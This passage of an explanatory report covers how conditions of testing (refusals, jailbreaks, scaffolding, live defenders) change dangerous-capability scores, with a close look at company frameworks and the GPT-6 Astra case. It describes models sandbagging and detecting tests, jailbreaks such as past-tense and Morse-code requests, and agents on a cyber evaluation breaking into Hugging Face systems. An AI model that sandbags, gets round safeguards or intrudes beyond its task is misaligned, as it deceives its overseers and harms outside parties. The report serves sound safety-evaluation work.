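# Should dangerous-capability thresholds be measured under benign or adversarial conditions?

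## What does it mean to measure a dangerous capability under benign or adversarial conditions?

A dangerous-capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI model, without safeguards, could seriously increase the risk of severe harm. Developers of the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, set such thresholds for cyberattacks, automated AI research, and help with biological and chemical weapons, and commit to stronger safeguards for any model that reaches one. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on these policies, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI's analysis of Anthropic's policy.

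Testers judge whether a model has reached a threshold by setting it tasks and counting how many it solves, and the count can change several-fold with the test conditions. Conditions are adversarial when an attacker tries to get past the model's safeguards, a defender tries to stop the model from succeeding, or the model itself works against the test. They are benign when none of these happens. Adversarial conditions can therefore produce a higher or lower score than benign ones.

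### What crossing a threshold sets off

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The framework has two levels, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of company policies, quotes in full. A model is at "High" if its abilities would significantly increase the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and at "Critical" if they would open a new kind of route with no ready precedent.

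A company may still release a model that crosses a threshold. Most policies use what *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls if-then commitments. For instance, if a model can meaningfully help novices make and use a biological weapon, the developer tightens its security, restricts how people can use the model and monitors that use in real time.

In practice, developers often plan or add safeguards before anyone has established that a model has crossed the threshold that calls for them. As its models approached the High threshold for biology in June 2025, OpenAI set out plans for stronger safeguards, wider testing, work with outside experts and extra security controls. In August 2026, the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might meet the Critical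 threshold for cyberattack. That evidence and a separate security incident made the company's work on monitoring and containing models during training more urgent. Bengio and colleagues report that several other developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold.

Tests are often used to rule a capability out, and this is getting harder. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the company's threshold for AI research, but added that ruling this out confidently was becoming increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. When a test is used this way, a score that is too low is the more dangerous mistake, because it lets a developer release a model with weaker protection than it needs. A score that is too high can also do harm by holding back a model that would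 have helped, for example, people who repair software flaws.

### How a test score stands in for a harm

Nobody can test for the harm itself, so evaluators link the threshold to a number through a series of substitutes. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, describe the usual procedure in four steps:

1. Evaluators work out how the model could cause harm. The result is a threat model: a description of who might cause the harm, with what resources and by what steps.
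2. They design proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the dangerous steps.
3. They try to get the model to do those tasks. This work is elicitation, and it covers prompting, tools, repeated attempts and further training.
4. If the model succeeds, the developer takes some action, such as withholding the release.

For biological weapons, the threat model might describe a novice who can read the literature but cannot make an experiment work. A suitable proxy is then a set of questions about laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among the large developers, lists virology troubleshooting tests whose scores are compared with those of medical professionals. For cyberattacks, a common proxy is the "capture the flag" exercise, in which the player has to get past the defences of a practice system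 and find hidden information.

A low score is evidence of safety only if three conditions hold. The threat model has to include every route that a real attacker would find. The proxy has to be necessary for the harm, so that a model that fails the proxy is also unable to cause the harm. Frontier Model Forum gives an example where this condition fails. Experts may agree that inventing a new biological threat is the hard step, and a model may be bad at it, yet the same model may help an attacker in some other way that nobody tested. Finally, the elicitation has to be good enough, because a model that could have solved a task with better prompting gets the same score as a model that could not. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or letting the model reason in writing before it answers, though it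 judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low.

The last step, from score to harm, is the least certain. The most direct evidence comes from uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. Researchers give one group of novices a model and another group only ordinary resources, then compare how far each gets through a simulated sequence of steps. But the Frontier Model Forum points out that the organisers give participants a clear goal, a laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain alone. To turn uplift into an estimate of risk, analysts also have to guess how many people would try and how often they would succeed outside the trial, and there is no agreed method for this. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a LessWrong post, argues that companies usually do not explain why their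 results, which often look strong, indicate safety at all.

### Capability and propensity

A model's capability is what it can do, and its propensity is what it tends to do. A model that can write malicious software but declines every request for it has the capability but lacks the propensity, at least in the situations tested.

Thresholds usually concern capability, which makes sense when the worry is misuse. The human attacker supplies the intention, so the model's own propensities matter only as an obstacle, and a weak one, because they can change with the wording of a request. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which harmful requests got past a model's safety training when the researchers simply put them in the past tense. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked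 in Morse code, a flaw discovered only after release. An evaluator has to think of such weaknesses beforehand, while an attacker can take as long as needed to find them. Developers also need to know about capability early, since it determines how strong the safeguards have to be.

Propensity still matters to the size of the risk. The Singapore Consensus treats it as necessary for judging how likely a capability is to cause harm. It matters most when the concern is a model acting on its own, because no human attacker supplies the intention. Anthropic's policy, as it stood in early 2026, addressed capability first and then propensity. If a model had crossed a capability threshold for AI research, the company would have had to make a written case about the risk of the model pursuing its own goals.

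Capability is less fixed than the contrast between benign and adversarial conditions suggests. Bengio and colleagues define capabilities in their glossary as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". Shoes and hills affect a person's ability to run a mile, but conditions make much more difference for AI models, and the one that matters most is whether the model will answer.

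### Refusals and the conditions of a test

A developer trains a language model on a very large body of text, then fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to shape how it behaves. Part of this fine-tuning teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, but the model mostly keeps the underlying ability to carry them out. According to the Frontier Model Forum, ordinary safety training masks capabilities that people with few resources can reach through jailbreaks (inputs that get a safeguarded model to answer a request it should refuse) or through basic fine-tuning of their own.

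A refusal and a failure both score zero, and telling them apart takes some care. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models refuse with and without tools, separately counts answers that decline on safety grounds and answers that cite inability, though one answer can do both. If a model responds that it cannot carry out an action because it has no tools in the conversation, but then explains how somebody else could, the study counts the answer as a non-refusal. An evaluator who checked only whether the action took place would record the model as harmless.

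Developers keep versions of their models for testing in which refusals are less likely to interfere. A helpful-only model is trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful requests, while the Frontier Model Forum uses "low-refusal" for versions with reduced restrictions. Barnett and Thiergart argue that testing for misuse may require giving evaluators more access than the public will ever get. If evaluators cannot produce the dangerous result with a helpful-only model and permission to fine-tune it, then a member of the public with a monitored account probably cannot either.

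The benign conditions therefore come in two kinds that measure very different things:

- **Standard conditions** are those of the released model, prompted in the ordinary way, with its refusals in place.
- **Cooperative conditions** are those in which refusals are absent, the model has tools, and the evaluators help it do its best. Much of the help comes from scaffolding, which is software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act.

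A test under standard conditions shows what an ordinary user would get, while a good test under cooperative conditions comes closer to showing what the model can do. The elicitation gap is the difference between the ability a test measured and the ability that more effort would bring out. It can be large even when the model no longer refuses requests.

Thresholds are defined for a model *without safeguards*, so a test under standard conditions cannot settle whether a model has crossed one. Such a test bears on residual risk, which remains with safeguards in place, rather than inherent risk, which the model would pose without them. Bengio and colleagues find that company policies commonly call for a capability test before safeguards are added and an analysis of residual risk afterwards. Confusion starts when someone uses a score from the residual-risk analysis to judge whether the model has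 crossed a threshold.

### Who is working against what

**An attacker against the safeguards** wants the model to succeed and tries to get past its refusals with jailbreaks or, if able to retrain the model, malicious fine-tuning. The model then scores higher than the released version because the attacker has recovered ability that refusals had hidden. The score may still fall short of the cooperative score, since a jailbroken model can answer less accurately than one that never learned to refuse. The share of normal accuracy lost this way is called the jailbreak tax. Fine-tuning may also add abilities the model lacked.

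Red teams, groups that look for vulnerabilities and routes to misuse, do much of this work. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a proposal for measuring harmful uplift, observes that red-team exercises tend to stop as soon as harmful content appears, and that the reports rarely include a comparison with what the same people could have done using a web search. The results are easy to overinterpret, because a successful jailbreak shows that a safeguard can fail but not how much of a hard task the model would then complete or whether its answer would be useful.

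**A defender or opponent may work against the model's success.** For example, the model may try to break into a network while staff look for intruders and shut them out, or play a game against someone who has studied its weaknesses. This opposition lowers the model's score, and safeguards are irrelevant here. Many proxy tasks have no such opponent. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the practice system typically has no one defending it, and a model that can break into it may do much worse where someone is watching. Adding a defender changes the task itself, so it affects whether the proxy resembles the harm.

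A model can work against a test by sandbagging, which means performing below its real ability. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers have observed this in experiments. They also report that models now distinguish more often between tests and real use, an ability called evaluation awareness. Awareness alone does not make a score wrong, because a model can recognize a test and still do its best. If the model does hold back, its score will be too low. Removing its refusals does not fix this, because a model can follow every instruction and still give wrong answers on purpose. Barnett and Thiergart consider this one reason nobody can yet justify claiming to have found the full extent of what a model could do autonomously.

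*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that most AI risk evaluations tend to underestimate worst-case risks. We would expect this when evaluators try less hard than a determined attacker, or when a model sandbags. A test that leaves out live defenders instead overestimates risk, and no general rule determines which error is larger.

### One invented model under six conditions

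The following numbers are invented. Suppose a developer has a set of cyberattack tasks and has decided that a model crosses the threshold if it solves 50% of them. The developer tests one model in six ways.

| Condition | Who works against what | Tasks solved | At or above 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model, ordinary prompts | Nobody (standard) | 4% | No |
| Released model, jailbroken | Attacker against the safeguards | 35% | No |
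| Refusals removed, plain prompts | Nobody (cooperative, with little effort) | 38% | No |
| Refusals removed, tools and repeated attempts | Nobody (cooperative) | 57% | Yes |
| Retrained for the task | Attacker against the safeguards | 66% | Yes |
| Refusals removed, tools, live defender | Defender against the model's success | 21% | No |

The model exceeds the threshold under two of the six conditions, one benign and one adversarial, so knowing only that a test was adversarial would not help anyone predict the result.

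The 4% score almost entirely measures refusal. Removing the refusals alone raises it to 38%, a difference of 34 percentage points. The jailbreak recovers 31 of those points, and its tax is the remaining 3 points divided by 38, or about 8%. A developer that stopped at this stage would have scores of 35% and 38% from quite different methods, both placing the model under the threshold. Both would understate the model's ability, because neither test gave it tools or more than one attempt. Those add another 19 points and require more work from the evaluator, but no attacker.

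The live defender then lowers the score from 57% to 21%, although the model's skills are the same in both tests. Which score is more useful depends on the threat model. The 21% is a better guide to attacks on a bank with a security team on duty, but a poor guide to attacks on a small clinic where nobody is watching. Likewise, the 35% applies to a stranger with an ordinary account and a jailbreak found online, and the 66% to someone who has the model's parameters and can retrain it. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so anyone with the necessary skill and computing power could retrain it.

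Sandbagging has no row of its own because it can affect any row. If the model deliberately failed one in five of the tasks it could solve, the 57% would become about 46%, and the developer would record the model as below the threshold and be unable to tell from the score that this was wrong.

A common remedy is a safety buffer, a margin between the score that triggers action and the score thought to be dangerous. A developer that could run only plain prompts, but knew from earlier models that tools and repeated attempts add about 20 points, could act at 30% instead of 50% and would have caught this model at 38%. The method works when the developer knows roughly what its test leaves out. It would not have helped a developer that tested only the released model and got 4%, and it gives little protection against sandbagging, because the model controls the size of the shortfall.

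## What do safety frameworks and laws say about test conditions?

Three company policies and two public texts set most of the rules. The policies are version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (in effect since July 2026). The public texts are the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53).

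The policies and the EU Code broadly agree that safeguards should not hide a model's capabilities. They differ in how hard evaluators must try to elicit those capabilities and how much each developer decides for itself.

| Text | Model under test | Elicitation | Where safeguards count |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A version that almost never refuses on safety grounds | Highest settings and best available scaffolding; fine-tuning if the weights will be public | In a separate report |
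| Google | The model as it would be without mitigations | Scaffolding, computing power and other additions that suit the threat | In a residual-risk assessment |
| Anthropic | Depends on the argument Anthropic makes | No specific tests fixed in advance | In the same risk report as capability |
| EU Code | Depends on the risk; outside evaluators get the version with the fewest safeguards | State of the art, and at least what relevant attackers could manage | In separate tests, then in the decision on whether the risk is acceptable |
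| SB 53 | The developer chooses | The developer chooses | The developer chooses, and publishes its approach |

### Which model evaluators test, and how hard they try

OpenAI says its evaluations should approximate "the full capability that the adversary contemplated by our threat model could extract". Evaluators therefore test a version of the model that almost never refuses requests on safety grounds, with the highest tier of settings and the best scaffolding they have. If the company plans to publish the model's weights (its parameters), they should also fine-tune it, as OpenAI did with its open-weight gpt-oss models.

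These are cooperative conditions, and the attacker matters only as a standard for how hard the testers should try. Because OpenAI removes the refusals itself, it doesn't have to find a jailbreak as good as the best one an outsider might find.

Google's evaluators add scaffolding, inference compute (the computing power a model uses while answering) and other augmentations suited to each threat scenario, to assess the systems that people will probably build with the model. Google's rules for this assessment concern what a model could do "without appropriate mitigations", but they are less explicit than OpenAI's about requiring a version that does not refuse requests.

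The EU Code has the most detailed elicitation rule of the five, in an appendix to its safety and security chapter. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, which the appendix says can include extra computing power, scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering. At a minimum, they must match what the misuse actors in the risk scenario could realistically elicit from the model, as well as the tools and scaffolding the model will have in ordinary use. Matching the attacker is a fairly low bar when the scenario involves a lone novice, but signatories must still meet the state-of-the-art requirement.

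The same appendix requires developers to choose techniques that reduce the risk of model deception during evaluations, including sandbagging. OpenAI treats sandbagging as a "Research Category", a capability it studies but does not yet track with formal thresholds. If a model turns out to sandbag, OpenAI plans either to find elicitation that overcomes it or to use a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored.

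OpenAI's biology tests of its model Astra illustrate how much the handling of refusals matters. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results on four laboratory troubleshooting tests that OpenAI uses for its High threshold. The tested model still refused some questions, so OpenAI calculated a second score that counts every refusal as a success.

| Test | Score with refusals as failures | Score with refusals as successes | Level that suggests High capability |
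|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Published lab protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Unpublished lab protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The adjustment changes the result on one test. The tacit-knowledge test has 60 questions about things that people usually learn only by working in the field. Astra's scores amount to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals or deliberately incomplete answers. Counting those 16 as correct gives 90%, which is an upper bound, because Astra would presumably have gotten some of them wrong. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, prefers to exclude refused questions, which would give 38 out of 44, or about 86%. Astra is over the 80% line by either method, but its raw score of 63% is well under it. OpenAI suspects that the test is saturated, meaning so easy that it no longer distinguishes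 between current models, so a score above 80% is less informative than it would have been a few years ago.

For the Critical threshold in biology, OpenAI also tested a helpful-only version of Astra, since it trains its models to refuse much of the relevant work. This made little difference to the scores. The helpful-only version did slightly better at predicting which bat coronaviruses could enter cells (0.45 against 0.42, with an indicative threshold of 0.75) and slightly worse at predicting how mutations change a human protein (0.35 against 0.40, with a threshold of 0.60). OpenAI used the better result on the protein test, which was still too low to suggest Critical capability.

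### Where the safeguards count

OpenAI used to handle this differently. In the first version of its framework, OpenAI (2023) gave each model two risk scores in every category, one before mitigations and one after, on a scale of low, medium, high and critical. The company would deploy a model only if its score after mitigations was medium or lower, and would develop it further only if that score was high or lower. A model that scored high or critical before mitigations could therefore be deployed if its safeguards lowered the second score to medium or below.

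This is reasonable if the second score measures how well the safeguards hold. But if evaluators repeat the capability test on a model that now refuses, and nobody tries to get past the refusals, the score will fall sharply even when the safeguards are weak. The 2025 version of the framework calls re-running capability evaluations on the safeguarded model a "flawed approach" and abandons it.

OpenAI now writes two reports. The Capabilities Report covers what the model can do, and the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, uses it to judge whether the model has crossed a threshold. The Safeguards Report then has to show that the protections are good enough. The company might argue that users cannot get past the model's refusals, that monitoring would catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. The framework suggests ways to test each argument against someone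 trying to defeat it. For instance, red teams can record how many attacks succeed for a given amount of resources, or see whether they can open a certain number of accounts without detection.

The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised the new version for its clearer thinking about how evaluations and mitigations fit together. It also pointed out that the safeguards sections do not specify a level of assurance. This omission matters because OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and its own leadership decides what is sufficient after advice from the Safety Advisory Group.

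Google makes the same division using the terms inherent and residual risk. If Google's inherent-risk assessment shows that a model is below every capability level in the framework, the company considers the risk acceptable without further argument about safeguards. If the model has reached a Critical Capability Level, Google's term for a dangerous-capability threshold, the company assesses residual risk using a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to deploy. The 2026 version adds "Tracked Capability Levels", which have lighter requirements, for significant risks that could appear earlier. For misuse, Google requires the residual-risk assessment only before external deployment, not for internal use.

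The residual risk a developer will accept can also change with what other companies release, even if its own model and safeguards stay the same. Google may take into account that a rival's public model is similarly capable and has few safeguards, because its own release would then add little risk. OpenAI has a comparable provision, but to use it the company must announce that it is relaxing its requirements, show that doing so does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Neither provision affects whether a model has crossed a threshold.

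The two kinds of assessment can give very different results, as they did for Astra. OpenAI offers vetted security professionals a configuration called Daybreak Blue, which has fewer restrictions on defensive work. On a set of tasks involving writing proof-of-concept exploits (programs that demonstrate that a software flaw is usable), Astra completed 2.4% without this access and 92% with it. The 2.4% figure mostly reflects the restrictions and is a poor guide to what a persistent attacker would get from Astra.

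OpenAI tested that separately, with attackers working against the safeguards. Its red teams could read Astra's chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes before answering) and the internal safeguard policies, neither of which an outside attacker would normally see. Known jailbreaks did not lead to a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench, which measures a model's ability to turn known flaws into working attacks. Automated searches found new jailbreaks that did elicit help with exploit development, and OpenAI added mitigations for them. Four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreaks that met the company's criteria, which include whether a jailbreak gets past the policy and how much ability the jailbroken model retains. The safeguard assessment therefore again includes a capability benchmark, but this time the model is tested while attackers try to get past its safeguards.

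### How the texts allow for what a test misses

OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people may later get from a model, because scaffolding and prompting keep improving. It promises to include this uncertainty in its assessments, watch for new techniques and reassess when needed, but there is no standard margin for the uncertainty. The company's automated tests have "indicative thresholds", and its Safety Advisory Group weighs the results together with other evidence, including more expensive studies by experts or outside evaluators if the group requests them.

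Google sets "alert thresholds" below each Critical Capability Level so that it gets a warning before a model can reach that level between full assessments. The gap between the two is the safety buffer, and Google may test more often or move the alert threshold if progress speeds up. It carries out a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, and afterwards only for versions with meaningful gains that could undermine the original case for safety.

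The adjustment can go the other way too. When a model sets off an alert, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level. If it still seems far away and the risk is acceptable, Google may update the alert threshold. This makes sense when a test has turned out to be too easy, but it also makes the buffer's protection depend on the judgement of the people who can change the threshold.

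Signatories to the EU Code must define risk tiers in terms of capabilities and add a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin should cover under-elicitation, improvements in capability after the assessment, and safeguards that people circumvent. After release, developers generally have to give independent evaluators access to the version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only model if one exists. The evaluators can then look for capabilities that the company's own tests failed to bring out.

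### Arguments in place of fixed tests

Anthropic has moved furthest from fixed tests. In its current policy, it acknowledges that it cannot specify in detail, ahead of time, which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Earlier versions relied on AI Safety Levels, predefined sets of protections tied to capability. The policy now centres on risk reports, in which Anthropic must explain how its models' capabilities, the threat models and the safeguards fit together, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

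The adversary in this policy is mainly someone working against the safeguards, and is stronger for more capable models. For a model that could help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams could not do much more harm by using the model or stealing its weights. For a model that could replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons, the argument should hold against well-resourced teams, and for one that could automate top-level research, it should hold against attackers backed by leading states. These recommendations are for the whole industry. Anthropic commits itself to separate, less demanding plans, arguing that one company cannot keep the overall risk low if its competitors do not follow.

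An argument can cover things that a fixed benchmark would miss, such as a model recognising the test, but it gives outsiders less to hold the company to. Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's, and suggests that third parties should eventually decide which arguments are adequate. For now, it aims to have outside experts review its reports.

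SB 53 leaves developers even more choice about test conditions. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a framework that describes how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, follow it, and publish summaries of their assessments when they release a new frontier model. The law defines catastrophic risk quite precisely, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving certain dangerous capabilities or behaviours. It has no comparable definition of an adequate test. A developer may test a helpful-only model with the best scaffolding or the released model with plain prompts, as long as it describes its approach and follows it. The law therefore mainly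 makes test conditions public and makes it harder for a company to quietly drop its own rules.

Companies have responded with additional documents. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices align with both the California law and the EU Code, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The new document has risk tiers for the EU Code's four specified risks: cyberattack, weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. OpenAI had removed manipulation from the Preparedness Framework in 2025.

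### AI research, where outside attackers matter less

Thresholds for AI research address a different danger: if models can do much of the work of improving AI, new capabilities may arrive faster than anyone can prepare for them. The developer's own employees are most likely to cause this.

Google generally accepts that outsiders may put far more effort into eliciting a capability than it puts into assessing the risk, so its tests have to be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, because it does not expect any other group to put significantly more effort into that than it does. To judge whether a model has reached the AI research threshold, Google may therefore use evidence of how much its own research has sped up, in addition to evaluations.

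This reasoning is partly sound, because thousands of skilled employees trying to get useful work out of a model elicit its capabilities more thoroughly than most test suites do. But their results arrive late, since people need time to learn how to use a new model and the effects on research take even longer to appear. A speed-up is also hard to attribute to the model when the company is hiring people and buying more chips at the same time.

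OpenAI combines the two kinds of evidence in its definitions. A model reaches High if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It reaches Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it has produced a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time needed in 2024 and sustained that pace for several months. OpenAI calls the scientist a leading indicator and the faster progress a lagging one. In September 2026 the company concluded that Astra was below High, partly from task-based tests. Astra scored 78% on 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. That score was below the level that would indicate High capability.

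Anthropic's threshold can also be met in two ways. One is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which has two parts:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress in overall AI capabilities at double the earlier rate. The comparison is with both the rate it would expect without significant AI help and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
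- It is plausible that the automation of research is responsible for a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend will lead to even more acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and three times as much efficiency, for a ninefold gain in effective scale. At double the rate, a single year would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). This is much harder to achieve than doubling each researcher's productivity, since twice the research input does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

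The policy covers progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it observes, so the company can treat the threshold as met based on a forecast, before any measurement shows the doubling. It also does not have to prove that automation caused the acceleration, because the policy requires only that this be plausible.

A threshold based on forecasts can apply before a dangerous model exists. Its weakness is that the company it governs makes the forecasts.

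### Astra: a threshold that applied before anyone was sure

In August 2026 OpenAI had to decide how to treat a model whose cyberattack ability was still uncertain. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if, with tools but without human help, it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maintainers) of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. The definition therefore includes some of the test conditions, since the model gets tools and the target has strong protections. It does not require a live security team to be defending the target.

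OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of preliminary results and expert judgement. It tightened security around the model, began monitoring all uses of Astra as an agent, including in training, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements.

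The framework's guideline for a Critical model is stricter than this. OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It halted only part of its development. After a separate incident in which OpenAI agents taking a cyber evaluation broke into systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, while smaller-scale work continued under tighter controls.

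Whether this met the guideline depends on how one reads "cannot rule out". Under the framework, OpenAI is supposed to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal decision, but the halt applies only once the model crosses it. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. On 18 August 2026, it was still saying that it would revise the framework.

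The uncertainty lasted 25 days, until OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first model to do so. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, but this was weak evidence because the benchmark uses publicly known flaws that the model could have seen in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one from memory and used that. OpenAI then built a new version of the benchmark from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two zero-days during the test.

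The most direct evidence came from laboratory attacks on real, widely used software. Astra could run up to 64 subordinate agents, and OpenAI's experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra had a working attack on a browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

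Irregular, a security laboratory that tested Astra independently, had more mixed results. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found serious zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Even with these results, whether one browser and one operating system amount to "many" hardened systems is debatable. OpenAI chose the more cautious interpretation, which seems right for a threshold meant to trigger protections.

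OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after the announcement, even though the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient, citing among other things a set of cyber jailbreak tests in which the model refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got access first, with paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers to follow within days. OpenAI restricted the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

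## How much does the score depend on the evaluator's effort?

Under cooperative conditions, a test is limited mainly by the evaluators' time, skill and money, and these can change the score a great deal. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a comparison of scaffolds on a general-assistant test, cites a case in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the 500 software engineering tasks in SWE-bench Verified with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation. A developer with a threshold at 50% would have concluded that the model was below it from the first score and above it from the second.

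### What evaluators can change

The prompt is the easiest thing for an evaluator to change. A few solved examples show the model what kind of answer to give, and an instruction to think step by step lets it write down intermediate results and build on them. Recent models mostly reason this way unprompted, so wording now makes less difference on simple tests. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes runs of one OpenAI open-weight model on 198 science questions with different prompts and settings. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, which is within the noise for so few questions.

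Tools and scaffolding matter more on long tasks. A model with tools can run its code and use the error messages to fix mistakes, instead of submitting code it has no way to test. Scaffolding also affects how much of a long session stays available to the model, for instance by replacing the early part with a summary. Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that scaffolds also affect how models fail. For both models tested, failures with one scaffold came mostly from poor reasoning, while another scaffold tended to run out of turns.

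Evaluators can also let the model work for longer. They usually set the limit in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and a higher limit lets the model explore, check its work and recover from mistakes. Repeated attempts help because a model picks its words partly at random, so a second attempt may take a different approach. Finally, evaluators can train the model on problems like those in the test, which may bring out an ability that it has but rarely uses.

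Some low scores come from problems that evaluators can fix. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models, published guidelines that separate "spurious" failures from real ones. Spurious failures include a bug that cuts off the instructions, a refusal, and a model submitting its answer unchecked with plenty of budget left. Under the guidelines, evaluators should fix these and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. A real failure, such as misunderstanding a technical concept, has no obvious fix. Evaluators should try to overcome it on a separate set of practice tasks, but if it still happens in the final test, it counts as a failure. METR called this advice informed guesswork and had not confirmed by experiment that failures fall neatly into these two groups.

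### Estimates from the GPT-4 era

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to compare the different techniques on one scale. Suppose developers train a model with computing power C, then give it a new tool, and its score rises. If a model without the tool would need to be trained with computing power C′ to get the same score, the tool's "compute-equivalent gain" is C′/C.

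Toolformer, for example, was a model with 6.7 billion parameters that could use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3's training took about 20 times as much computing power, so on those tests the tools helped more than a 20-fold increase in training computing power would have. Most of the techniques in the survey were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and the fine-tuning they needed typically took less than 1% of the computing power used in the original training.

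These estimates are rough, since Davidson and colleagues took them from other people's published results. The gains are also often limited to certain tasks, as with a calculator, which helps mainly with arithmetic. But because the improvements cost little, many people could make them after a model's release, which is why Davidson and colleagues suggested a safety buffer.

In an experiment that accompanied its guidelines, METR (2024) tested how much evaluators could improve the performance of a model that its developer had already fine-tuned. GPT-4 before any fine-tuning, using a simple scaffold, solved about 5% of 195 tasks, which included programming, repairing servers and answering difficult questions. The June 2023 version, which OpenAI had fine-tuned, solved 30% with the same scaffold. METR then added better prompts and tools, along with a second model that picked the best of eight possible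 actions at every step. This raised the score to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

The two results are compatible if most of the gain comes from the first competent effort. METR tentatively drew roughly that conclusion, though it expected that substantial improvement was still possible. It also found that its agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, so a larger token budget would have helped very little in 2024.

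### What larger budgets bring out now

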